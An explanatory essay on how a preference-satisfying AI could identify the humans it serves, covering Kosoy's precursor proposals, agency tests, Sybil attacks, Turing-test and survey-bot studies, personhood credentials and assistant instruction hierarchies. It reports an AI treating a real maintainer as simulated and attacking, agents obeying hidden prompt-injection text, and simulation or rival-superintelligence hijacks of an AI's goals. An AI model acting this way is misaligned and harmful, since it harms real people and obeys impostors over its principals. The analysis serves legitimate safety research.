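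Kosoy names two other weaknesses. The definition of a precursor may have major conceptual holes, which only more mathematical work can rule out. And once the AI is confident that it has found and classified its precursors correctly, it will defer to its users only as far as its inferred goals require. If it confidently leaves someone out, that person can't count on being able to correct it.

### Whoever is at the keyboard

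Kosoy also proposed avoiding much of the sorting by having the AI look for one particular user instead of every human. The AI would identify the user as the agent whose actions and observations are most closely tied to its own.

To measure this, the AI calculates how much another agent's observations would reveal about the AI's action if it acted at random at some moment. This quantity is called mutual information. Suppose the AI displays one of eight symbols at random, four letters and four digits. A user who reads the screen gets 3 bits of information about the symbol. A colleague who is told only whether it was a letter or a digit gets 1 bit, and a villager on another continent gets none.

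The AI also needs to account for how long its influence takes to come back to it. The user might see the symbol and type a reply within seconds. The colleague's reaction might take ten minutes to reach the AI, and the villager's might take years or never arrive. To a first approximation, the user is the precursor whose reaction reaches the AI soonest.

Information flows less freely from the user to the AI, because a camera can't record every nerve signal in someone's brain. Kosoy therefore suggests choosing a time limit that only the user should be able to meet, and selecting the agent that meets it with the most mutual information.

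*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* imagines an AI being switched on in a room with its user, a camera, and a display the user can read. It warns that nothing else in the room should count as an agent, or designers risk an AI version of *The Fly*, the film in which a teleportation machine fuses a scientist with an insect that got in with him.

The cat is more likely than the fly to be mistaken for the programmer. If it sleeps on the keyboard, its loop with the AI is about as short as the programmer's, though it won't learn much from the symbols. A strict enough limit on mutual information would exclude it, and a threshold for agency might too. But neither test checks whether an agent is human, so a chess-playing robot left in the chair could pass both.

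Finding the right agent also means finding where that agent begins and ends. A human's inputs could be defined as the light reaching the retina or as the voltages at the edge of the brain. If designers attach sensors to the user's muscles, the AI might treat the sensors as the source of the user's actions. Kosoy hopes that a definition of "agent" that applies to programs will determine these boundaries by itself, but she doesn't know what boundaries it would give for a human.

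### Combining the goals

In the assistance step, for each remaining hypothesis about the universe, the AI infers the goals of the humans it has found there and combines those goals. It then has to combine the results across hypotheses. Kosoy suggests either putting the results on a common scale or choosing a policy by a vote among the hypotheses, weighted by their starting probabilities.

The AI uses what people wanted before it could influence them. If it later altered the programmer to make her easier to please, the altered programmer wouldn't be a precursor, and the AI would still judge the result by the original programmer's goals. The programmer also doesn't send the AI a reward signal that it could tamper with. Soto explains that her actions in the world are enough evidence of her goals, whether or not she directs any of them at the AI.

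Roughly, an AI built on the original theory could never treat an additional running program as bad, a flaw that mattered a great deal for this step. If the programmer wanted nobody to simulate a person in agony, for example, the AI would ignore that wish. Kosoy described this as the strongest objection to the theory, but she has since reported a solution that seems satisfactory.

Her name for the proposal has changed twice since 2022, first to Physicalist Superimitation and then to Computational Superimitation. The specification in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* runs as follows for each hypothesis:

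1. Identify all the agents.
2. Identify the user among them.
3. If there is no user, or more than one, discard the hypothesis.
4. Infer the user's goal.

The AI then chooses the policy that does best on average across its hypotheses, judging the outcome under each one by the preferences of that hypothesis's user. In an optional last step, the possible users bargain with one another.

This version can find the user without a classifier of humans, but it serves only one person. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* leaves the extension to groups as an exercise for the reader, but suggests that the AI might arrange cooperation among everyone who could have affected its creation. If two people at one desk both met the conditions for being the user, the AI would discard the true hypothesis and choose among false ones that contained exactly one user.

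Kosoy calls the proposal informal. In a more recent discussion, she said she hopes one day to build a superintelligent AI on some version of it, but only once the theory is much more developed and its assumptions have been extensively validated through further theory and scaled-down models. Waiting for stronger evidence would also have to be infeasible because other developers were about to build an unaligned superintelligence and refused to coordinate on a pause.

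### A simulated universe with another user in it

Kosoy's AI prefers simple hypotheses, as scientists do. Each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its starting probability, so one that is 20 bits shorter than another starts out about a million times as likely. Some candidates will be simulation hypotheses, in which the AI and everything it can see are running on a computer in another universe. A universe with simple laws that contains such a computer might take fewer bits to describe than the one people live in.

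The simulators in such a hypothesis could have chosen not to run the AI, so they are its precursors. If the AI believed the hypothesis and took them for its users, it would pursue their goals instead of the programmer's, even if the simulators didn't exist.

Mythos 5 treated one real maintainer as simulated and kept attacking. An AI built to satisfy human preferences could be perfectly considerate and still work for people who don't exist.

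Kosoy says that describing the world from outside makes this less likely. An AI that describes the world from its own viewpoint needs a long extra rule to translate physics into camera images, and that rule counts against the true hypothesis. Her AI doesn't need the rule because it finds itself by its source code. She still wanted the malign class as a second defence.

Soto doubted that a classifier could do this job. The AI has to search an enormous range of hypotheses to find the true one, and these could include simulators that resemble humans in any respect the classifier checks. A model of human thinking would need to be very precise to exclude them all. Kosoy answered that she no longer thought such a model necessary, because the test for the user could mostly pick out the right person without it. The evidence would refute any simulation that didn't match what the AI sees. A simulation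 that did match would have to include the programmer reading the screen and typing replies, so the programmer would interact with the AI as closely in the simulation as in reality.

Soto replied that a simulator could add tiny delays wherever the AI wasn't yet sure of the details, such as inside the programmer's brain. Kosoy pointed out that the test uses a threshold, and a slightly slower programmer would still meet it. She worried more that the simulators might use an imitation of the programmer that was good enough to fool the AI but too crude to count as an agent. The programmer would then disappear from the list of candidates. She said the definition might have to accept crudely simulated agents, and that the details would need more mathematics.

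Kosoy compared defending against so many possible attacks to cryptography, where protocols can resist every attack within a stated model. The comparison shows that a large number of attacks doesn't rule out a defense, but cryptographers have precise definitions, and she doesn't yet have the theorem she wants. Roughly, it would establish that two agents in the same universe who start with similar beliefs and share most of their evidence will come to agree. The AI could then believe a simulation hypothesis only if the programmer, reasoning well, would believe it too. The argument also assumes that the programmer is the kind of agent the theory describes, which Kosoy says is unclear.

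Soto's other main objection was to the definition of "running". Suppose one program searches for a proof that a set of axioms contradicts itself, and another searches for evidence that it doesn't. Only one can succeed, so the output of either reveals the output of the other. Even if the universe runs only the first, a change in the second's output would still go with a change in the physical world, so the theory implies that both are running. It identifies programs whose outputs the universe contains information about, which can include programs the universe isn't running.

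Soto then used this to test whether the theory would identify people who aren't there. Imagine a program that simulates a man in a room, gives him an electric shock if a computer finds a contradiction in the axioms, and outputs whether he screamed. A program that only searches for the contradiction, without simulating anyone, could output the same one bit. Would the theory imply that a man was suffering when only the search was run?

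Kosoy said no, because if there were really a man in the room, the universe would also contain everything else he did and said along the way, and the plain search contains none of that. Soto accepted the answer. It suggests a good general rule for person detectors, that one humanlike output is weak evidence of a person and a connected stream of them is much stronger evidence. A loudspeaker that repeats "I am satisfied" would fail this test, though a detailed enough fake might pass.

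### Testing agents by changing what their actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2022) define an agent, roughly, as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. To find agents, they experimentally change how parts of a system influence one another and record which parts change their behaviour in response.

Suppose that pressing a lever gives a rat food, and an experimenter reverses the wiring so that the food comes only when the rat leaves the lever alone. A rat that learns to leave it alone passes the test. A stone resting on the lever fails, because it stays where it is. Whether a thermostat passes depends on what one includes in the system. If switching the heater on began to cool the room, an installed thermostat would keep doing it, so the thermostat alone fails. But its manufacturer would have wired it differently if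 heaters had always worked that way, so the thermostat and its manufacturer together might pass.

This avoids the mannequin problem without penalizing complexity, since nothing that happens to the pavement will make a mannequin adapt. It classifies the six cases on the list much as PreDCA does. The cat and the company adapt, and so does the baby, who will try something else if crying stops bringing milk. A woman in a coma doesn't adapt, and neither does a man whose brain damage is so severe that he can't learn from what follows his movements.

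The experiments could also be intrusive. An AI might learn a lot about a family by secretly changing what their light switches do, but the family would have good reason to object. Instead of running such experiments, the AI would normally have to predict their results from its world model, so its judgments about what is an agent would be no better than that model.

Other measures, including those in *Agents and Devices* and *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, do not use experiments. They differ from Kosoy's in the information they require and in how they treat simple behaviour. None of these measures, including Kosoy's, refers to anything unique to humans.

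### Why a threshold for agency won't separate people from everything else

Imagine that an AI has scored five candidates on some such measure. The numbers are invented, but the order is plausible.

| Candidate | Agency score |
|---|---|
| A chess program | 40 |
| The programmer | 25 |
| Her cat | 10 |
| Her baby | 6 |
| A mannequin | 0 |

Any cut-off that includes the baby also includes the cat and the chess program. A cut-off of 15 excludes both the cat and the baby, and no cut-off excludes the chess program while keeping the programmer. Singer argued that any test of mental abilities demanding enough to exclude all animals also excludes some humans, and this applies to agency too. Machines add a difficulty at the other end of the scale, because they pass more clearly as they get better at pursuing goals.

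An upper limit on the score wouldn't help for long. It might exclude the chess program, but other software will score about the same as a person, and an upload running on a faster computer might score higher than she did when she was alive.

Using the score as a weight would be worse than using a cut-off. If c(i), the factor for how much something counts as human, were proportional to agency, the chess program would have more influence than the programmer, and her baby would have about a quarter as much as she would. People who are ill, confused or very young would lose influence because they are bad at getting what they want.

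Agency is still a useful first filter for an AI looking for people whose goals it can infer. It excludes lamp-posts, posters and photographs, and it explains why a mannequin's apparent wish to stand still should not count. It also suits most adults, because people who pursue goals leave evidence of what those goals are. Designers would have to use some other rule, such as one based on living human biology, to include the people it misses and exclude cats, companies and software.

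Kosoy's own proposals don't rely on agency alone. PreDCA also uses the AI's history, and then needs a classifier that doesn't exist. The later version selects the agent in front of the screen, which is human only if the designers made sure that a human was sitting there.

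## Can someone fake being a person, or being the person in charge?

An AI built to satisfy the preferences of the 100 residents of a block of flats is deciding what to put on the roof. Sixty residents want a garden and 40 want solar panels. If one of the 40 registers 21 invented residents who all want panels, panels win 61 to 60.

Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, in which someone gains extra influence in a system by posing as many separate participants. An AI might count a woman with two accounts twice by accident, but here someone causes the error deliberately. Unlike the copies of an uploaded teacher, the 21 residents have no preferences, so counting them is clearly a mistake.

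### Why it is hard to count strangers

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur considers a computer that knows others only through their messages. The computer can use cryptography to confirm that two messages came from the same sender, because only the holder of a secret key can sign with it. But one sender can hold a thousand keys and so pose as a thousand senders. Douceur argues that two senders can directly show they are distinct only by performing a task that one couldn't manage alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time it takes to solve one.

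Douceur proves four limits on tests of this kind:

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can pass as ρ participants.
- If the tests don't all happen at once, an attacker can pass as any number of participants by using the same resources again for each.
- If newcomers can join once q accepted members vouch for them, q attackers can let in any number of fakes. Fewer attackers can do it if they have enough resources.
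- If members run their tests at different times, even one attacker with minimal resources can get several names accepted. The number is the count of honest members divided by q, rounded down.

Suppose the block's AI asks each resident to solve a puzzle that takes a cheap laptop an hour. In that hour, someone with a computer 22 times as fast could solve one puzzle as themselves and 21 as invented neighbours. Asking four neighbours to vouch for each name would be no safer if they checked on different days. With 100 honest residents, a cheat could show a different name to each group of four and get 25 names accepted.

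Douceur concludes that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible unless three conditions hold. All participants must have nearly equal resources, everyone must test everyone else at the same time, and the number of participants who must vouch for an identity must exceed the number of cheats in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for any large system.

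Unlike computer accounts, people can be in only one place at a time. If all the residents stood in the courtyard at noon, the caretaker could count them. This method would be much harder to use for a city, and it would miss anyone who couldn't get out of bed.

Otherwise, the system needs an authority to certify identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that trusted certification was the most popular solution, but noted that the authority must ensure each participant gets exactly one identity. Douceur offers no method for doing that.

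### A vote that false names can't swing

If the AI can't stop people from inventing names, it could use a voting rule that gives them no reason to. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies every neutral rule for anonymous votes, including rules that use chance, under which nobody can ever gain by casting extra votes or by not voting. A neutral rule treats all the options alike.

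All the rules that qualify have the same form. With some fixed probability k, the rule picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random. If there is at least one vote and every vote prefers the same option of the two, that option wins. If the voters disagree, a fair coin decides between them.

If the only options are a garden and panels, a 60 to 40 split and a 99 to 1 split both lead to a coin toss. Even a unanimous choice wins only with probability 1 − k/2.

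The proof for two options is short. Let p be the chance that panels win. One more vote for panels can't lower p, or the person casting it would do better not to vote. If somebody has already voted for panels, one more vote for panels can't raise p either, or the earlier voter would cast it under a false name. Because the votes are anonymous, the rule can't treat a genuine newcomer differently from a false name. So after the first vote for panels, further votes for panels don't change p, and the same holds for the garden. A split of 60 to 40 must then give the same p as a split of 1 to 1, which is one half because the rule treats the options alike.

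The rule resists false voters only by ignoring most real ones. It also assumes that the cheater is a voter. Suppose k is 0 and all 100 residents want the garden, so the garden is certain to win. A salesman from the solar company could make the result a coin toss by inventing a single resident.

In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (2008), Wagman and Conitzer point out that such results assume extra votes are free, and consider what changes if they cost something. Suppose a false name costs £1 and getting the preferred roof is worth £50 to each resident. The AI could choose at random, giving the leading option a 50 per cent chance plus 2 percentage points for each vote in its lead. The garden, which leads by 20 votes, would win 90 per cent of the time. An extra vote for panels would raise their chance by 2 percentage points, which is worth 2 per cent of £50, or £1,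 to the person who cast it. That equals the cost of the false name, so nobody would gain by cheating alone.

The 40 panel supporters could still gain by cheating together, since a £1 false name would be worth £40 to the group. The arrangement also fails if false names become cheaper. Much of their cost used to come from needing a person to play each one.

### Programs that pass as people in conversation

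In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 such games with students and online workers. Some of the language models were told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The rest had only basic instructions to pass as human.

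Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, repeated the game in Finnish. They expected the model to do worse because it had probably been trained on less Finnish and spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They let the model write its own instructions for playing a human. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's description more closely than earlier researchers and set no time limit.

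| Test | Model | Time limit | Games | Interrogator took the program for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 254 | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 141 | 36% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 150 | 59% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | None | 36 | 44%, with 8% undecided |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | None | 37 | 3% |

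A figure above 50 per cent means interrogators found the program more convincing than the real person. They weren't guessing, since they chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23 per cent of the time in the five-minute games.

The Finnish test is too small to show that judges could not tell the difference. Of the 33 who decided, 17 were right, which is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about a third to about two thirds. The more useful finding is that judges who relied on slang and style were wrong more often than right.

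Temtsin and colleagues think it is premature to claim that models have passed the Turing test, because only one of their 37 interrogators chose wrongly. But they tested GPT-4-Turbo, which is several generations old, and models still passed when Jones and Bergen tripled the length of the game. The age of the model probably explains much of the difference, and an untimed test of a current model would settle the question.

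An AI that decided who was human from text alone would be in the interrogator's position, though it could avoid some of the interrogators' mistakes. In the five-minute games, asking about the weather or human experiences worked worst, perhaps because models have learned from so much writing about these subjects. Sending nonsense, or telling the witness to ignore its instructions, worked best. Interrogators who knew more about language models did no better than the others.

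### Invented people in surveys

A preference-satisfying AI might learn what people want from surveys. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that answers surveys as an invented person with an age, an income and a home state. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention checks, questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. Westwood also examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents. Adding between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead.

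In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave the same survey to 211 people in person and to respondents on seven online platforms to find out how often programs actually answer surveys. Their five best tests looked for signs such as unnaturally fast or even typing. Only 2.4 per cent of the people tested in person failed any of them. Online, the failure rate ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent among respondents from Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

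If every program failed, and honest people failed as rarely online as in person, about 4 per cent of the Prolific respondents and 40 per cent of the Mechanical Turk respondents would be programs. The second assumption is doubtful, because people may paste in text or look up answers when no researcher is watching.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study with lower estimates. The study flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16 per cent of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and hasn't let outside researchers test its detector, as Westwood pointed out. Still, both studies found far more suspect answers on Mechanical Turk than anywhere else, so it matters a great deal where a survey gets its respondents.

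Some respondents are people who hand part of the work to a program. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* found in a pilot study on Prolific that 45 per cent of participants tried to copy or paste something on a page with an open-ended question. This doesn't prove that a language model wrote the answer, but if one did, even a perfect person detector would find nothing wrong, because a real person is at the keyboard. The AI would then attribute the program's preferences to that person.

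Suppose the block's AI polls residents online, and a fraction f of the respondents are programs that all favour panels. The garden's share falls from 60 per cent to 60 × (1 − f) per cent, which is less than half once f exceeds one sixth. On two of the seven platforms, more than one sixth of respondents failed the tests.

Programs that answer surveys for a few dollars have no particular reason to favour panels, and if they split evenly the garden would keep its lead. But their errors needn't cancel out. When Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys, the average rating was 2.47 among respondents who failed the tests and 1.04 among those who passed. An AI agent can also write coherently and at length about a shampoo it has never used (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026, *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*). In the formula for a preference-satisfying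 AI, such an agent would have a detailed u(i), the measure of what it seems to want, even though its c(i) should be 0.

Cost still provides some protection. An expert who knew the tests in advance built an agent that evaded every test it tried to evade, but it spent $6.23 on each survey to earn $1. That loss would deter someone who wanted the dollar, but it might not deter someone who wanted solar panels and could fake 21 residents at that price for $131.

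### Proving that you are one person

In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues propose a way to certify that someone is a real person without revealing who they are. A later paper with the same main title, *Personhood Credentials* (2025), describes the three parties involved: a user, an issuer and a service provider. The issuer checks that the user is a real person who hasn't enrolled before, then gives them a digital credential. When a website requires proof, the user's phone supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. Without learning the user's name, the website can confirm that they are a certified person and, with a suitable design, refuse them a second account.

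Companies have begun to use such a system. World, a project that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, uses a device called the Orb to photograph people's faces and irises and confirm that each is a unique human. Torpey (2026) reports in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that World made its identity check available to Zoom's business customers in October 2026, so that people on video calls can prove they aren't deepfakes. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World is offering banks related tools, including one for verifying AI agents.

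Critics of such schemes worry about privacy. To stop people enrolling twice, the issuer must be able to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, so some record derived from their bodies must be kept. If that record leaks, people can't change their eyes as they would a password. Consent is also doubtful when an employer makes the request, and World is offering to put Orbs in its clients' offices.

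The comparison also shuts some people out by mistake. Suppose the irises of two different people wrongly match once in a billion comparisons. With 20 million people enrolled, the system would reject about one newcomer in 50 as a duplicate. This is an individuation error, because the system counts two people as one. Others may be shut out because they have damaged irises, no phone, or no scanner within reach, or because they have good reason to hide from their government.

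A credential also doesn't show who is using it. The panel supporters could pay 21 outsiders to enrol and hand over their phones. If the AI accepted credentials from three issuers that didn't compare records, 11 residents could each enrol with all three, giving them 22 extra votes in total.

Even so, credentials could make false names much harder to create, which is useful in a vote. Using "holds a credential" as an AI's definition of "human" would be far more dangerous. A baby or a man in a coma who had never enrolled would then have a c(i) of 0, and the AI would ignore any harm to them. As with the uploaded teacher's copies, designers could weight votes and harm separately and use credentials only for votes.

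### Whose instructions does an assistant follow?

A proof of personhood can show that a human is speaking on a Zoom call, but that human could be a fraudster posing as the finance director. An AI has to identify who gave an instruction before deciding whether to act on it.

The companies that make today's assistants decide who is in charge mostly by role. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should give weight to instructions from its principals, which are Anthropic itself, operators (the businesses that build products on Claude) and users (whoever interacts with those products). A party's status depends on its role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity it is, so another AI can be an operator or a user.

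OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has also ranked instructions by source. In the 2025 editions, OpenAI's own rules came first, then those of the developer who built the product, then the user's requests. Text in a quotation, an attachment or a search result had no authority by default. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. That wording refers to humans explicitly, but an assistant usually can't check whether a human wrote a typed message, so it has to infer the intent from whatever arrives as the user's message.

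An assistant that goes by role can therefore know whom to obey without knowing who is human, but it can't tell from roles whose welfare matters. Anthropic treats the two questions separately, so when Claude bargains on a user's behalf, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party even though they aren't a principal. A preference-satisfying AI has to serve everyone, including people who have no role in any of its conversations.

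### Instructions from the wrong person

Roles help only if the assistant can tell who said what. An assistant that reads a web page for its user takes in the user's request and the page's text together, and the page may contain instructions. If the assistant follows them, it treats the page's author as a principal. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

Zhang and colleagues used the same weakness to catch programs. Two of their five best tests used transparent text, which a person wouldn't see, to tell the reader to give a specific and unlikely answer. They gave the survey to three commercial agents, ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Manus, with simple directions for completing it undetected. Each hidden instruction caught the agents in more than 40 per cent of runs, and fewer than 2 per cent of the people tested in person failed either test.

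This probably overstates how often the agents would obey a harmful instruction. The hidden instruction was only to give an odd answer, and following the instructions on a survey page is part of completing a survey. But obeying it also exposed the agents, which their users had told them to avoid.

An impostor can also claim to be the assistant's owner or maker. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should by default be suspicious of unverified claims that a message is from Anthropic. It should also be more wary when someone claims authority to loosen its restrictions than when someone asks it to be more careful. This makes sense because an impostor who persuades an assistant to be more careful seldom does much damage. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen it, Anthropic wants it to stop helping and become passive, rather than look for a new owner.

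### A description that the wrong minds can meet

Designers might identify the person an AI should serve by a detailed description instead of a role. A reader of Yudkowsky's argument about unnatural categories imagined giving an AI a DNA sequence, some low-resolution brain scans and records of daily life, and having it work out what the person who fits them would want after reflection. In this scenario, the AI grows more powerful and meets a rival superintelligence that cares only about sorting pebbles into correct heaps. The rival simulates vast numbers of beings that fit the description but would, after reflection, desperately want the pebbles sorted. The AI concludes that these are the people it is meant to serve, so it helps sort the pebbles.

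If the rival made a million such beings and the AI weighed every match equally, the intended person would have about a millionth of the influence. The AI would be serving the wrong beings even if its person detector were excellent and those beings were people with real wishes about pebbles.

The attack works because many different minds are compatible with a description such as a blurry brain scan, and the rival can choose those that want what it wants. More of the same detail wouldn't help much, because a rival that knows the person's DNA can copy a longer sequence as easily as a shorter one. Detail about what the person values would help, because a being that matched it closely would want much the same things as the person. But if the designers could write down those values, they would already have solved most of the problem that the AI was supposed to solve.

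Another approach is to identify the person by history, for example as the woman who was sitting at a certain desk when the designers first switched the AI on. Beings the rival makes later can't meet that condition, however closely they resemble her. Kosoy's concept of precursors, the agents that could have stopped the AI from existing, similarly excludes beings made later. The rival would then have to deceive the AI about the past, perhaps by persuading it that its world was a simulation with a different user.

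Someone far less capable than a superintelligent rival could try a small version of this attack. If a home assistant recognises its owner by a profile of her voice and a few facts about her life, anyone with recordings of her and access to her social media could try to match it. Here too, the profile describes the owner but doesn't ensure that only she can match it.

### When the person in charge narrows the definition

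An attacker can also change the result by removing people. If someone convinces the block's AI that 21 of the garden's 60 supporters aren't residents, panels win by 40 to 39. Changing the result by adding fake panel supporters would also take 21.

The easiest way to exclude people from a machine's protection is to control its definition of "human". Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey three laws, the first of which forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics* notes that many of the plots depend on quibbles over terms such as "human". In *Robots and Empire* (1985), the people of the planet Solaria have taught robots there that only people with a Solarian accent are human. The robots can then kill visitors from other worlds without breaking the First Law as they understand it. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), set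 many thousands of years later, the Solarians have redesigned their own bodies and regard other humans as less than fully human.

An inspector couldn't detect the change from the wording of the First Law. The robots could still predict that a visitor will bleed, scream and die, because the error isn't in their world model. The accent only determines which beings the law protects. It is a poor test even for the Solarians' purposes, since a spy could learn the accent and a Solarian baby doesn't have one yet.

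An impostor has to deceive the AI, but the Solarians were the robots' rightful owners and could instruct them on who counted as human. An AI that reliably follows its principals would not prevent this, and might make it easier. The people who are no longer counted as human have the most reason to object, but a robot that doesn't regard them as human has no duty to obey them.

Narrowing who counts can start as a sensible precaution. After discovering 21 false residents, the manager of the flats might tell the AI to count only people with a credential. If the manager also wanted panels, he or she could hold enrolment on a weekday morning, when many of the garden's supporters were at work. Everyone on the list would be real, but it could leave out many of those supporters.

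Hibbard suggests that existing members decide by consensus who joins the list, which would stop a cheat from adding false names on their own. But if consensus means everyone must agree, one hostile member could keep out every newcomer, including every baby born after the list began. Letting a majority decide would end that veto, but if the majority could also remove members, 51 residents could strike off the other 49.

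## Can a design tolerate mistakes about who is human?

Every way of finding people makes some mistakes, so designers also need a preference-satisfying AI that does little harm when it is wrong. Four cases help test the proposed remedies: a mannequin the AI takes for a person, a sleeping man it misses under a pile of coats, a six-month-old baby, and Ruth, the retired teacher who now runs as software.

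### Treating doubtful cases as people

The most cautious remedy is to count anything that might be a person. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* defends a broad version that covers every sentient being, meaning every being able to have good or bad experiences. A non-negligible chance that something is sentient is enough to include it, because some chance of harm is worse than none.

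This rule includes the baby and stops anyone from deleting Ruth to free disk space. It helps the man under the coats only if the AI has some doubt that they are just coats. If the detector puts the chance of a person being there at one in a million, no workable threshold will include him.

The rule's drawback is the weight it gives to non-humans. In the department store with ten people and 90 mannequins, counting each mannequin as a full person gives the mannequins 90 per cent of the total weight, compared with 15 per cent under credence weighting.

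Someone could also exploit the rule. Suppose a new hospital is worth 1 unit to each of 1,000 townspeople, and an opponent covers the site with talking dolls that beg not to be moved. If the AI counts each doll as a person who would lose 10 units, the opponent can stop the hospital with 101 dolls, which cost £505 at £5 each. If the AI instead gives each doll a weight of 0.02, the opponent would need 5,001 dolls, which cost £25,005.

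A more limited form of caution is to count something that might be human when a plan would harm it, but give the AI no credit for creating or pleasing it. The AI would then gain nothing by making large numbers of mannequins and satisfying their supposed preferences. The mannequins could still delay the hospital, but only until someone looked inside one, and nobody knows how to do an equivalent check on a million digital minds.

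Moret wants future digital minds to count too, but doesn't want to reward the AI for creating crowds of easily satisfied ones. Moret's AI would therefore serve only the beings that exist when it acts, and include new ones once they exist. The existing beings would know that the newcomers' preferences would count, so they wouldn't want the AI to create a crowd that could outvote them. This restrains the AI, but it doesn't stop a person or a rival AI from creating such a crowd, and Moret's AI would have to serve the new minds as soon as they existed.

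Moret also acknowledges that including more kinds of being can make a detection error worse. An AI that valued digital minds would have more reason to create them than one that ignored them, so it might create vast numbers and then fail to notice that they were suffering.

### A fixed list of everyone alive at launch

Designers could avoid most doubtful cases by listing, or simply pointing to, the humans who are alive when they switch the AI on. Yudkowsky has remarked that hardly anything now alive is ambiguous between person and non-person, because most of the possible in-between creatures don't exist. His exceptions included chimpanzees, frozen patients and Terri Schiavo.

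Like PreDCA, such a list excludes anything made after the launch, including new mannequins, invented residents and crowds of contented minds.

But pointing at eight billion people is difficult. If the designers missed one person in a million, they would leave out 8,000 people permanently. Any mannequin they listed by mistake would also stay on the list.

A list of people fixed at launch would leave out everyone born afterward. About 130 million babies are born each year, so within ten years the list would omit more than a billion living people. After about 120 years, everyone on it would be dead, and the AI would have nobody to serve unless it went on satisfying the wishes of the dead.

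Until then, people born later would depend on how much the listed people cared about them. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) thinks that leaving out children, who are about a quarter of humanity, might not matter much if their parents were included, because parents invest heavily in their children. Baum worries more about later generations, since people tend to value the future less than the present. Suppose a plan gives 1 unit to each of ten listed people and takes 1 unit from each of 100 people born later. If each of those losses bothers each listed person by 1/200 of a unit, the plan scores 10 − 5 = +5 and goes ahead, although its true score is 10 − 100 = −90.

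Ruth was on the list if she was alive at the launch. The list doesn't settle whether her place passes to the upload, so the designers would need a rule of succession. They could let the upload inherit one place and share it with any copies.

### Letting the first members add others

Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's plan for an AI to do what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. It also starts with everyone now alive, but it can include others if the living would want that under those conditions. Children born later would almost certainly be included, since nearly everyone wants the next generation to count.

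Arbital uses this possibility to explain why designers needn't include other mammals at the start. If mammals ought to have a say, people would realise this after enough thought, and the AI would add them. If they ought not to, including them from the start might make the mistake permanent. Extrapolated animals might also want alarming things, such as ruling over other animals and letting them suffer.

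Arbital concedes that similar arguments would justify leaving out everybody except the people who built the AI. Its main argument is therefore for including everyone who could object to being left out, which animals and the dead can't do. A large majority could still choose to include someone who has died, such as the physicist Leo Szilard.

A commenter on the entry doubts that this leads to equal shares. If the aim is to avoid conflict, the obvious approach would be to give each person enough influence to keep them cooperating, which would leave a baby with very little. Equal shares would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, who are well placed to cause trouble.

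Moret objects to starting with only humans by imagining an AI that extrapolates only men's wishes, or only those of the chief executive whose company built it. Women might do well under the AI that starts with men, if men who had thought for long enough came to care about them equally. But few people would accept that risk when they could include women from the beginning. Moret thinks animals and digital minds face a greater risk, because people care less about beings unlike themselves, and cites factory farming as evidence.

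Arbital's answer is that strength of feeling can count as well as numbers. Most people would gain little from hurting animals, so a small group that strongly opposed it could prevail. But determined minorities can also be dangerous. In a 2023 addition to the entry, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with pointing out a problem that arises if the parties bargain knowing that, should they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person will become dictator. Suppose one person in 100 wants to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For everyone else, the expected value of failure is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so they would give the would-be tormentors almost anything to avoid it.

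Baum identifies a circularity in any plan of this kind. Designers can't leave the AI to work out whose views to include, because it would first need a group to consult. Democracies face the same problem over "who gets to vote on who gets to vote", and American women gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. That example offers some hope, since those in power did eventually include others. But women could argue and march for the vote, whereas a person the AI mistakes for an object can't campaign to be included.

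The people already included may also have a reason to refuse to admit those who were missed. Suppose the AI in the block of flats has missed 21 real residents who all want solar panels. Admitting them would turn a 60 to 40 win for the garden into a 61 to 60 win for panels, so the garden's supporters would do better to keep the 21 out, unless extrapolation made those supporters fairer. Wrongly including a large group could be even harder to correct. If the AI began with more digital minds than humans, the digital minds could vote down any proposal to remove them.

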